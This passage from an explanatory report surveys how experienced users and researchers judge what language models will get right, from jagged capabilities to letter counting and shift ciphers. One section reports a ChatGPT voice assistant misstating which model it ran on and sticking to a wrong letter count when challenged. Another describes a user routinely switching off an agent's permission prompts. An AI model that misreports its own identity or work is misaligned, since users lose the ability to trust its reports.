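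In the same interview, Karpathy says that developers' choice of training data also matters. OpenAI's models became much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Karpathy attributes much of this improvement to a large amount of chess data that OpenAI had added to pretraining, though some people saw it as a sign of general progress. Chess was equally verifiable before and after, so verifiability can't explain the improvement. Developers also build more practice environments for work that is worth more money, such as programming. Karpathy now uses "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care'" to explain jaggedness, such as a model that can reorganize a 100,000-line program yet advises someone to walk to a car wash.

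The addition probably makes the rule more accurate but harder to use. Anyone can consider whether a program could score a task, but few developers say what they trained on. Karpathy found that models could not simplify the code of microGPT, his minimal program for training a language model, and says it felt as if he was outside what reinforcement learning had covered. He may be right, but he inferred this after the models failed. To predict a result in advance, a user has to guess what developers cared about, and commercial value is only a rough guide. Karpathy also thinks developers can make almost everything verifiable to some extent, for instance by having a panel of LLMs judge writing. If they do, the slow group of tasks will shrink.

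A task can be easy for a user to check but hard to verify automatically in training. Anyone can see at a glance that a drawing of a bicycle is wrong, but it is hard to write a program that scores such drawings. Automatic verification affects how often the model will be right, whereas a user who can easily check the output is more likely to notice when it is wrong.

### Supply the facts, and prefer well-documented tasks

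A model is more reliable on common knowledge than on exact details, which is why some users compare it to a "lossy encyclopedia". Its parameters also contain nothing from after its training cutoff. When Willison wrote his guide in March 2025, the cutoff for OpenAI's models was usually October 2023 or May 2024, so their training data didn't include later changes to software libraries. He therefore pastes recent examples into the prompt. For a tool that extracts text from images and PDF files, he supplied working code for the two libraries it needed. In a post that Willison quotes, Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, says he prefers the term "context engineering" to "prompt engineering" and describes the skill as giving the model everything it would need for the task to be plausibly solvable.

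This rule assumes that the user knows which facts matter. Willison described his publishing job carefully, but he didn't think to mention the setting that caused the trouble. The rule can also lead users to do research that an agent would do better. The historian Mark Humphries, whose account Willison reported in November 2026, asked GPT-6.2 Astra who had made an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. In 22 minutes, with little guidance, the model found a diary that placed the vicomte de Chabot near one of the sketchbook's locations five days before a date in the book. It suggested that Chabot's travel journal, which had to be ordered from a university, might settle the question. This gave Humphries an easy way to check a difficult piece of research, and the journal confirmed the answer. A historian who had first gathered all the documents for the model might not have thought to order that one.

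For similar reasons, users often prefer tasks with many written examples. Willison chooses stable, popular libraries partly because the training data will contain plenty of code that uses them. In one case he specified a Python function that would use well-known tools to download and check a database. Claude wrote it in 15 seconds, and he reckons it would have taken him nearly 15 minutes. A drawback is that a model asked to suggest a library will tend to leave out newer ones.

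The rule is more misleading when people apply it to skills. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. As Willison notes in his review of that year, the organizers write new problems for each competition, so the training data could not have contained them. Someone who expected models to succeed only when their training data included close examples would have predicted failure. The number of examples better predicts whether a model knows the details of a particular tool than whether it can solve a problem of a kind it was trained to solve.

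### Split long jobs and restart cluttered conversations

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a ten-step job without an error only about 60% of the time, if errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Checking each step stops early mistakes from spoiling later steps. For complicated programs, Willison asks for a simple version first, checks that it works and then adds to it. Checking early also helped with his history page, because he corrected the data before Claude Code built anything on it.

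He also starts a new conversation when the old one has stopped being useful. The model continues from all the earlier messages, including any abandoned plans and wrong answers. Starting again removes these, but it also removes useful decisions, which the user then has to supply again.

Splitting a job into parts can hide mistakes in how the parts fit together. Karpathy built an app called MenuGen in which people signed in with a Google account and bought credits through the payment service Stripe. His agent matched payments to accounts by email address, so a customer who used different addresses for Google and Stripe might never have received the credits. Separate tests of sign-in and payment would have missed this mistake, because each worked on its own.

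Agents have also made splitting tasks less necessary. Mollick got a complete adventure game, including the art, from a single prompt to Claude Code, and used two more prompts to test and publish it. But he had no particular game in mind, and he says delegation is harder when the user needs something specific. Splitting is still useful when the user would want to change direction partway through.

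### Repeat a question before trusting the answer

Because a model's answers can vary, a user can ask a question several times and check whether the answers agree. This works best in a new conversation each time, since otherwise the model's input will include its earlier answer. Disagreement can warn even a user who doesn't know the right answer. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals", it produced four different numbers.

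Agreement between answers is harder to interpret. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and a user asks it the same question twice. If the two attempts are independent, and two wrong answers match only one time in ten, then matching answers are right about 98% of the time. But if the model always gives the same answer to the same question, right or wrong, then the two answers always match and are still right only 70% of the time, so the user learns nothing by asking again.

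In One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, Mollick asked several models, ten times each, to rate the prospects of a company that would deliver guacamole by drone on a scale from 1 to 10. He would have given the idea 2 at most. Each model's ratings were quite consistent, but the models differed widely. Grok rated the idea highly, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave it lower scores. Someone who asked only Grok could have mistaken its consistency for good judgement. Asking models from different companies would have revealed the disagreement, although models trained on similar text may share a mistake.

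### Keep private test tasks and rerun them

Willison advises users to write down tasks that a model can't do and try them again on later models. A new success shows a change in what models can do on work the user cares about, which a public test score may not show. Mollick notes that many public tests and their answers are in training data, and that it is often unclear what the tests measure. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that using benchmarks to predict when AI will be able to do a job is fundamentally flawed, and gives GDPval, a carefully built benchmark, as an example.

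Mollick still values GDPval as an example for organizations to follow, because it compares systems on realistic work. ChatGPT did better on sales managers' work and Claude on financial advisers', a difference that a single overall score would have hidden. He recommends that organizations build tests from their own work, run each one several times, have experts grade the results and repeat the tests several times a year.

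Willison's best-known test asks a model to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. He chose it because pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw and he thought no laboratory would train a model for the task. The test worked for a while as a rough comparison, but it also became famous. In February 2026, Google's Jeff Dean posted an animation of a cycling pelican alongside other animals on wheels, and Willison wondered whether the laboratories had been paying attention to his test. Two months later, a small model running on his laptop drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7. Willison took this mainly as evidence that the test was no longer useful (*The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, 2026).

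A new variant still showed differences between models. When someone suggested an opossum on an electric scooter, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 drew one that Willison considered far better than those from the other models he tried. A private test therefore needs new examples as well as secrecy, and it needs to resemble the work the user wants done.

### How experienced users learn, and what they revised

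Willison and Mollick both say they learned mostly by using the models a lot. By March 2025 Willison had built 83 small apps by prompting LLMs, and he recommends trying absurd ideas to find out what works. Mollick gives new models his own writing exercises, games and academic papers. Karpathy also advises being suspicious of the system and learning from experience what it can do.

Knowledge of the subject also matters, since the people best able to delegate a task are often those who could have done it themselves. Mollick asked a class made up mostly of executive MBA students, few of whom had ever written code, to create a startup in four days. He estimates that they got about ten times as far as students used to get in a semester, and credits their ability to define a task and recognize a bad financial model or medical report. In a podcast recorded in November 2026, Willison said that he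 could work so fast with agents because of his engineering skills.

Experience also goes out of date. Willison began 2025 by predicting that agents would not take off, partly because models were too gullible. By the end of the year he considered himself half right. Nobody had built an assistant that could do anything a user asked, but agents had become extremely useful for programming and search. He had also started to rely on AI search for complex questions, after finding earlier versions questionable. In January, Willison (2026) wrote that the models released in November had improved only incrementally but crossed an "invisible capability line", after which they could handle much harder programming problems. Karpathy noticed the same change in December, when he could no longer remember the last time he had corrected an agent's code. *November Inflection* (2026) describes a programmer with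 almost four decades of experience who stopped writing code by hand at about that time.

Mollick's 2024 book recommended either dividing work between person and AI or having them work closely together. By autumn 2026 he had added a third way of working, which he calls the conjurer. The user summons agents, gives them a job and judges the results. He considers this the most powerful way to use AI, but warns that users lose control over how the agents do the job.

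These impressions come from enthusiasts, and enthusiasm can distort them. Willison says he got carried away over the holidays after the November releases. One of his projects was a slow, buggy version of JavaScript that nobody needed, and he has since retired quite a few projects from that period.

A run of good results can also make users careless. Most programming agents ask permission before almost every action, but Willison usually turns this off. He knows an agent could delete his files or leak his passwords, and says the problem is that nothing has gone wrong yet. The security researcher Johann Rehberger compares this habit to NASA's before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when successful launches led people to stop taking a known fault seriously. If an agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster in each session, a user would still have about a 60% chance of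 getting through 500 sessions without one.

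## How well people guess what a model will get right

People who learn what a model can do by using it cannot try every task, so they see a few answers and guess how it will do on the next task. Several experiments have compared such guesses with models' actual results. Many of them used models from 2023 or earlier, so their accuracy figures are out of date. Their findings about people are probably less dated, because people's habits of inference change more slowly than models do.

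### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what they call the human generalization function. They write it as

b(x | x′, f)

which stands for a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, after seeing how it answered another question, x′. To measure it, they asked people how likely an LLM was to get a question right, showed them an LLM's answer to a different question, and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 test sets that covered subjects such as law, mathematics and moral philosophy. Participants did not know which model they were judging.

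In a pilot, most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged. Few people would expect a model's knowledge of a sitcom to predict much about its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, an early language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those. BERT could predict the changes well above chance, so people must generalize in fairly regular ways. It predicted that a wrong answer changes people's minds more often than a right one (46% of the time against 32%).

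These regular inferences can still be wrong. Participants who saw Llama-2, an open model from 2023, correctly answer a question about consumer spending became more confident that it could solve a short arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. Others who saw it keep track of which footballer was playing in which position became more confident that it could answer an almost identical question, which it also got wrong.

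A stronger model can therefore be less useful than a weaker one. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user may reasonably give the first model only arithmetic and the second model all three kinds of question. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the first model gets all 100 right and the second gets 200 out of 300. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the models are equally useful, with 100 points each. If a wrong answer loses three points, the weaker model still scores 100, but the stronger one scores −100.

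To look for this effect in eight real models, the researchers scored each forecast as follows:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the person's confidence that it would be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A person should give the model a question only if b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers then divided the score by the highest possible score, so a perfect forecaster would get 1.

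At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models (0.569). At 99% it had the worst (0.379), behind Alpaca, a far weaker model (0.392). This is weak evidence that the ranking reverses, because the gap is small and comes from a sample of 500 question pairs that uses BERT's estimates in place of people's beliefs. The low scores matter more than the ranking. At the 99% threshold almost all the weight falls on questions that the model gets wrong, so a score near 0.38 means that people would have been roughly 60% confident that the model would get those questions right, which is much too high for a cautious user.

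### Judging by what people find hard

Most people would expect anyone who can do multivariable calculus to manage the single-variable kind. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call the use of this sort of expectation for AI "human projection". In their model, the difficulty that a person expects an AI to have with a task is

λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (actual difficulty for the AI)

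where λ runs from 0, for someone who doesn't project at all, to 1, for someone who judges the AI entirely by human difficulty.

One study used 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test to check whether ChatGPT misses the questions that people find hard. A question's difficulty was the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 in August 2023, got 82% right, and the adults got 67%. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, including the easiest, so human difficulty did not help predict which ones it would miss.

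The 911 people who forecast ChatGPT's results gave it, on average, an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, which was very close to its actual accuracy. However, their forecasts were too high for the easiest questions (about 90%) and too low for the hardest (65%). They could predict to some extent which questions ChatGPT would get right, but much less well than other participants could predict which ones people would get right.

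Seeing results sometimes made the projection worse. A success on a hard question raised people's confidence more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy question lowered it more than a failure on a hard one. Neither reaction was justified for ChatGPT, though both make sense for a student, because someone who misses an easy question probably can't do the hard ones.

The same habit can discourage people from using a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as advice on baby food, but only the first looks like a misunderstanding that a person might have. Of the parents who saw more reasonable mistakes, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw stranger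 ones. Dewey's answers were mostly very useful, and the strangeness of a mistake was not good evidence of how useful its other answers were.

Giving models only easy tasks may not be enough to make them reliable. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Unlike in the school mathematics test, questions that were easier for people were generally easier for the models too. But the researchers found no range of easy questions where either the models made no mistakes or people reliably caught them. The larger and more heavily trained models also gave plausible wrong answers to many questions that earlier models had avoided answering.

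Together, the two studies suggest that how hard people find a task can be a fair guide to a model's average success on some kinds of task and useless on others, and that answers to easy questions still need checking if a mistake would be serious. We can't assume their error rates hold for current models. A model that now gets 99.9% of easy sums right may be safe enough for most purposes.

More recent work suggests that the mismatch persists. *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, compares people and models on the same competition mathematics problems. It reports that difficulty for models differs from difficulty for people, and that the difference grows when the model reasons at greater length. At least on these problems, longer reasoning has therefore not made human difficulty a better guide to what a model will get right.

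### Consultants inside and outside the frontier

Forecasting errors matter most when they change what people do. The experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that gave the jagged frontier its name shows how much such errors may affect people's work. It involved 758 people at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that the researchers judged to be inside the frontier, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without AI, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better. On a task that the researchers chose because it was outside the frontier, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

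Dreyfuss and Raux cite this as a loss that occurs when consultants misjudge whether a task is beyond the AI. That reading is plausible, but the main results measure the quality of the work, and someone may accept a bad answer because they forecast badly or because they didn't check it. Users can also misjudge how much a model has helped them, as programmers have when estimating its effect on their speed. The size of the loss is specific to GPT-4 in 2023 and to one task, but the same problem would arise with any model whose weaknesses the user can't see.

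People misjudge what an AI will get right partly because they expect its different abilities to be highly correlated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that they kept expecting this even after seeing evidence against it. This is compatible with the finding that, for most random pairs of questions, seeing how an AI does on one doesn't change people's beliefs about how it will do on the other. People don't connect a question about a sitcom with one about arithmetic, but within a field like mathematics they readily assume that one ability implies another.

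Dreyfuss and Raux apply this assumption to a manager who chooses between people and an AI for an easy task and a hard one, and who projects human difficulty completely (λ = 1). If the AI beats people at the hard task, the manager concludes that it is more able overall and gives it the easy task too. If it does worse than people at the easy task, the manager concludes that it is less able and gives it neither. Using the AI for only one task is therefore never stable, even when it would be the best choice.

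### Describing a model as a machine or a companion

Small changes in wording seem to have little effect on how people see AI, though describing models in less human terms might help if people judge them too much like people. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans several pages of articles about LLMs or recommendation systems. One version stated that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other replaced this with "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as who is responsible when AI does harm and whether it will outperform doctors.

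The researchers compared the changes using Bayes factors, which express how much better one hypothesis explains the data than another. When results for both technologies were combined, the data favoured the hypothesis that wording made no difference on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. A separate group of 97 people became clearly more negative about AI's effect on society after reading articles about its dangers. Reading could therefore change opinions within one session, though the study can't rule out a slow effect from years of human-like language. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, also found that describing LLMs in human-like or computational terms in a news story didn't change which mental capacities 529 people ascribed to them.

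A more direct message can change those beliefs, but making a model seem less human doesn't necessarily make people trust it less. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people videos of up to five minutes that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. The three versions were based on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. People who watched the companion video attributed more mental capacities to LLMs than everyone else (2.76 against 2.40 on a seven-point scale), but trusted LLMs' output less than people who watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77).

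In August 2025 the researchers tested whether the videos affected what people did. They gave 604 participants eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Half of the responses were correct, and half of the correct responses and half of the incorrect ones contradicted themselves. Participants chose the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the video they had watched made almost no difference.

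The machine video had one effect: its viewers agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory responses, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. In this experiment, rejecting more of these responses could not by itself make anyone more accurate, because they were as likely to be right as wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra vigilance may be useful. Self-contradiction may be a better warning sign outside the experiment, in which case the video would help. Participants agreed with more of Theta's incorrect answers (80%) than its correct ones (71%), so they got only about 45% of questions right. The researchers think people's own mistaken beliefs may explain this.

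How much people rely on an LLM's advice is also related to which mental abilities they think it has. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 people judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then received advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. When the advice contradicted their first answer, they switched 58% of the time. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent, meaning better at things like planning and memory, took more advice. People who credited it with more experience, such as happiness or fear, took slightly less. The study also found strong evidence against the idea that people who think ChatGPT is conscious take more of its advice, although those people said they trusted it more in general.

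Colombatto and colleagues measured these beliefs without trying to change them, so their results don't show that persuading someone that an LLM isn't intelligent would reduce reliance. The results also don't show which belief leads to better decisions. The advice actually came from earlier human participants and was right about 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants' own first answers, so taking it hardly changed their accuracy. People who received better advice weren't noticeably more willing to take it.

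The best evidence that a description can improve decisions comes from a second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux. They set up a choice between people and an AI on two sets of mathematics questions:

| Questions | People's success rate | AI's success rate | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school level | 78% | 66% | People |
| High-school level | 23% | 66% | AI |

Participants practised by choosing who should answer each of 60 questions, one at a time, and seeing whether their choice succeeded. They then chose who should answer ten more questions of each kind. Some dealt with "Morgan", an AI that had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. For others, the researchers called the AI a "black box" and removed the human touches.

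The best choice was to use the AI only for the hard questions. With Morgan, 55% of participants did this and 34% used the AI for every question. With the black box, 73% made the best choice and 15% used the AI for everything. This shows better judgement as well as lower trust, since refusing to use the AI at all would have been a worse mistake than overusing it. On average, the best choice would give 14.4 correct answers to the 20 final questions, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything and 10.1 from using people for everything.

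But this sample had only 117 participants. In an earlier sample of 309, the black-box version also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it did not increase the share who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many of those participants hadn't realized which questions were hard for people, so they labelled the questions more clearly the second time. That explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the first result. The black-box version also changed the name, the picture and the wording together, so we can't tell which of these mattered. Participants also had plenty of feedback, and none of these studies showed that a mechanical description makes people better at forecasting which answers will be right without such practice.

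### Asking the model, or measuring it

A user could also ask the model how likely it is to succeed. Such forecasts can be scored in two ways. Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the actual success rate. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfectly separating successes from failures gives 1.

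Suppose a model forecasts its chance of success on five tasks. It gives 90%, 80% and 60% for the three it completes, and 70% and 50% for the two it fails. Its average forecast is 70% and its success rate is 60%, so it is overconfident by 10 percentage points. The success has the higher forecast in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.83. Subtracting 10 points from every forecast would remove the overconfidence but leave the AUROC unchanged.

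Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models improved from one version to the next. The researchers switched off extended reasoning because a reasoning model might otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast.

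They then offered the models nine contracts in a row. A model could decline a contract or attempt the task, gaining $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. If p is the chance of success, the expected profit is 2p − 1 dollars, so the model should accept when p is above 50%. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could do half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that predicted its successes perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

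After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, which raised its profits. Its AUROC did not improve, but its forecasts were already good enough that the contracts it accepted were better than average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost nothing. The models' decisions were sensible given their forecasts, so the main problem was that the forecasts were too high. A user who knows that a model is overconfident can compensate by requiring a higher stated confidence before giving it a task.

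Asking a model again partway through a task whether it will succeed may not help. On 500 longer programming tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested became more overconfident as they worked, but most of the OpenAI models became modestly better at separating successes from failures. Reasoning models were no better than the others. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may forecast better.

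People may not be much better than models at predicting their own results. In an earlier study by Cash and colleagues, which Barkan and colleagues cite, models usually predicted their own results about as well as people predicted theirs, or better, in tasks using trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures. This comparison does not measure how well a user can forecast a model's results.

Users sometimes need to know whether a model suits a whole task before they run it on thousands of cases. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) studied 316 tasks in which a model reads a table row describing, for example, a patient or survey respondent, and estimates the chance of some outcome. For each task, they measured how well the model's estimates separated the rows where the outcome occurred from those where it didn't. They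 then checked whether a user could have predicted this result from information available without the right answers.

The spread of the model's estimates across the rows was a more reliable guide than asking the model to rate its own ability. A model that gives almost the same estimate for every patient probably can't tell them apart, and a user can notice this without knowing the patients' outcomes. The researchers recommend using such checks to choose which tasks to investigate further, but still want a test against known answers when the stakes are high.

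Ren and colleagues also found that success on one task was weak evidence about another, even with the same data. For GPT-4o-mini, differences between datasets explained only 19% of the variation in performance, and the other 81% was between tasks on the same dataset. Some of the variation between tasks arose because some outcomes are harder to predict by any method. When they compared the model with a conventional statistical method trained on the right answers, the share explained by the dataset rose to 53%. The model seems to be better at some subjects than others, but a user who finds that it predicts people's incomes well from a survey can't assume that it will predict their health well.

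Other researchers train a separate program to predict a model's success from its past results. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduces ADeLe, which rates each question's demands on 18 scales, including kinds of reasoning and knowledge, so that a predictor can compare them with the model's past results. *PredictaBoard* (2025) scores a model and its predictor together. The user sets an acceptable error rate, and the pair scores well if the predictor can accept many questions while keeping errors below that rate. By this standard, a slightly weaker model with predictable failures can beat a stronger one whose failures are hard to predict, as in the calculus example.

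The most direct way to predict whether a model will succeed is to examine its internal activity before it answers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* did this with linear probes, which are simple formulas that turn that activity into a forecast. On mathematics and programming tasks, the probes predicted success much better than the length of the question or the words in it. The researchers then used the forecasts to send each question to a suitable model from a group. This did better than using the best single model for everything, and it cut the cost by up to 70% on one set of mathematics problems. Users of commercial chatbots can't see the model's internal activity, so for now they can benefit from such forecasts only if the company that runs the model uses them.

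## Counting letters and decoding ciphers

In 2024, many leading models said that "strawberry" contains two r's, a mistake that someone who judges models by what people find hard wouldn't expect. The usual explanation is that the architecture gives the model tokens instead of letters. Researchers have attributed another well-known failure, on simple ciphers, to what models learn in pretraining. Both explanations imply predictions specific enough to test, and models have changed a great deal since the explanations first appeared.

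### How tokens hide spelling

GPT-4o's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024). The model receives one number for each token, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's. The model can only learn that from its training text.

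A model also has to learn a word's spelling many times over. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" differently depending on capitals, spaces and punctuation. In capitals, the word becomes "ST", "RAW", "B" and "ERRY". Sixteen ways of writing it involve 22 different tokens.

Models learn a lot of spelling this way. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models a sentence that merely mentioned a word, then applied linear probes to the models' internal activity. In every model, the probes could recover the word's first letter, last letter and most frequent letter better than crude clues such as its length would allow. About 70% of this information was already in the token embedding, the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token before it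 calculates anything else. So it is too strong to say that a model knows nothing about letters, though it doesn't receive them as input.

### Token boundaries or repeated letters

If hidden spelling were the main problem, errors should depend on how the tokenizer splits a word. Fu and colleagues tested this by asking eight models to count every letter in 10,000 words. The best model, GPT-4o, made at least one mistake in 17% of the words. The models mostly miscounted letters that occur more than once, and they usually undercounted them. They rarely listed letters that weren't in the word.

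When a letter occurred exactly twice, the models made about the same number of errors whether the two copies were in one token or in different tokens. GPT-4o's errors had a correlation of 0.50 with the number of repeated letters in a word, but only 0.19 with the number of tokens. Word frequency made almost no difference. Fu and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty is counting.

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) found a similar result for counting letters, but not for finding a letter's position. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time, and its accuracy was unrelated to the number of tokens. When asked where a letter first or last appears in a word, it was right only about 64% of the time and did worse when the letter was inside a long token. This makes sense if a model has learned roughly which letters a token contains but is less sure of their order.

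Tokens also seem to matter when a model has to say how long a word is. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models English words and random strings of the same lengths. Tokenizers cut the random strings into shorter pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for English, so the random strings should be easier if tokens matter, whereas familiarity should favor the English words. Of 197 comparisons across several letter tasks, 172 showed no clear difference, and random strings were easier in 23 of the other 25.

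In the most direct test, Rabe and colleagues trained two versions of a small model, with about 800 million parameters, on the same text and built the letters of each token into the embeddings of one version. Adding the letters raised accuracy at counting a letter from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither version ever spelled a word backwards correctly. Hidden spelling was clearly part of the problem, but the model that had the letters still got most of the counts wrong. A larger model might have made better use of them.

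Some models may work out the right count and then suppress it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested small models on questions whose answers were one, two or three equally often. The models did little better than guessing, and several nearly always answered "1". Yet probes could read the correct count from the models' earlier layers, and a few components in the last layers lowered its probability. The probes may have relied on clues other than counting. Acharya and colleagues found that a probe can guess counts from clues such as word length, and they had to remove these clues before they could measure counting. Datta and colleagues did not use such controls, so their evidence that the models had counted correctly is weaker than it looks.

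The token explanation therefore correctly implies that tasks involving letters may be much harder for a model than they look, but it is a poor guide to which words will cause trouble. Repeated letters in a word were a better predictor of GPT-4o's miscounts than the word's tokens.

### Spelling out, reasoning and code

Fu and colleagues told the models to give only the answer, as did Uzan and Pinter. A model that first writes "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y" has split the word into mostly single letters, so it no longer relies on stored information about which letters are in "berry". In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) tested several popular explanations for letter-counting failures, including tokenization, and rejected the idea that LLMs are inherently unable to count letters. According to Fu and colleagues, Xu and Ma recommended having the model reason before it answers.

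Spelling the word out doesn't guarantee a correct count. In a video that spread widely in September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly but said that it contained three e's instead of four, and stuck to this when the user objected. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reports that the assistant had named GPT-6 as its underlying model. An OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode was running an older model, which could pass questions to a stronger one but hadn't done so. The video is therefore poor evidence about GPT-6, but it shows that a user may not know which model is answering and that asking the assistant may not help.

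Longer reasoning had mixed effects in the open models that Larni and colleagues tested. DeepSeek-R1 improved on several tasks when it reasoned, but Qwen3.6-27B's score for recognizing palindromes, words that read the same in both directions, fell from 95.2% to 88.6%. No model could reliably copy the text between two given character positions in a document of a few hundred words. The best model succeeded 6.75% of the time.

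A one-line program does that task perfectly, because it works on characters. Counting letters is similar. If a model writes and runs code to count the r's in "strawberry", the result doesn't depend on how the word is split into tokens or how well the model remembers its spelling, as long as the model copies the word into the program correctly. A user who needs an exact count should ask the model to write and run code.

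When a model doesn't use code, a correct answer to the famous strawberry question is weak evidence that it can count letters in other words. Rabe and colleagues found in November 2025 that leading chatbots answered the plain question correctly but failed on easily found variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r. They also saw signs that developers had trained models on the question itself. On April 28, 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that it could now count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba* (2026) reports that a user soon posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT counted one r in "cranberry", which has three. When the reporter tried GPT-5.5, it counted two.

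These are single attempts, so they show that the errors still happened but not how often. Larni and colleagues report how accurately models in the Qwen3.5 family give the length of a word. With four examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 69.8% for the model with 2 billion parameters to 88.0% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion. All three read tokens, so knowing that would not have helped a user decide which of them to trust. The strongest commercial models are probably better still, but a user who relies on their quick answers should test them on words less famous than "strawberry".

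### A cipher that depends on what is common

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. To read a message, one moves each letter back by the same number. With a shift of 13, the word "Fgnl" decodes as follows:

| Letter received | Place in alphabet | Minus 13 | Add 26 if below 1 | Letter sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
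| F | 6 | −7 | 19 | S |
| G | 7 | −6 | 20 | T |
| N | 14 | 1 | 1 | A |
| L | 12 | −1 | 25 | Y |

With a shift of 12, the sender would write "Efmk", and the reader would subtract 12 from each number. Anyone who can decode one shift can decode the other, so a user who expected a model to behave like a person would expect the same accuracy for both.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* that a system's training task leaves traces in everything it does, much as human backs ache because the mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs. Autoregression here means predicting the next word from the words before it. People on internet forums hide spoilers by shifting each letter by 13 places, so a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in online text than a shift of 12. The researchers therefore expected a model trained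 on such text to be better at decoding a shift of 13.

They also expected the content of the message to matter. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a decoded message given the coded text is

P(message | code) ∝ P(code | message) × P(message)

The first factor on the right measures how well the message fits the code, and the second measures how likely the message is as English. A perfect decoder gives every wrong message a fit of zero, so the second factor makes no difference. A model that cannot determine the fit exactly will tend to produce likely sentences.

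One test sentence says that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 answered "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores the fit of "chanted" at 0.9 and that of "changed" at 0.1, but assigns "changed" 50 times the probability in such a sentence. Multiplying fit by relative probability gives 0.9 for "chanted" and 5 for "changed", so the model will favor "changed" by more than five to one.

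McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

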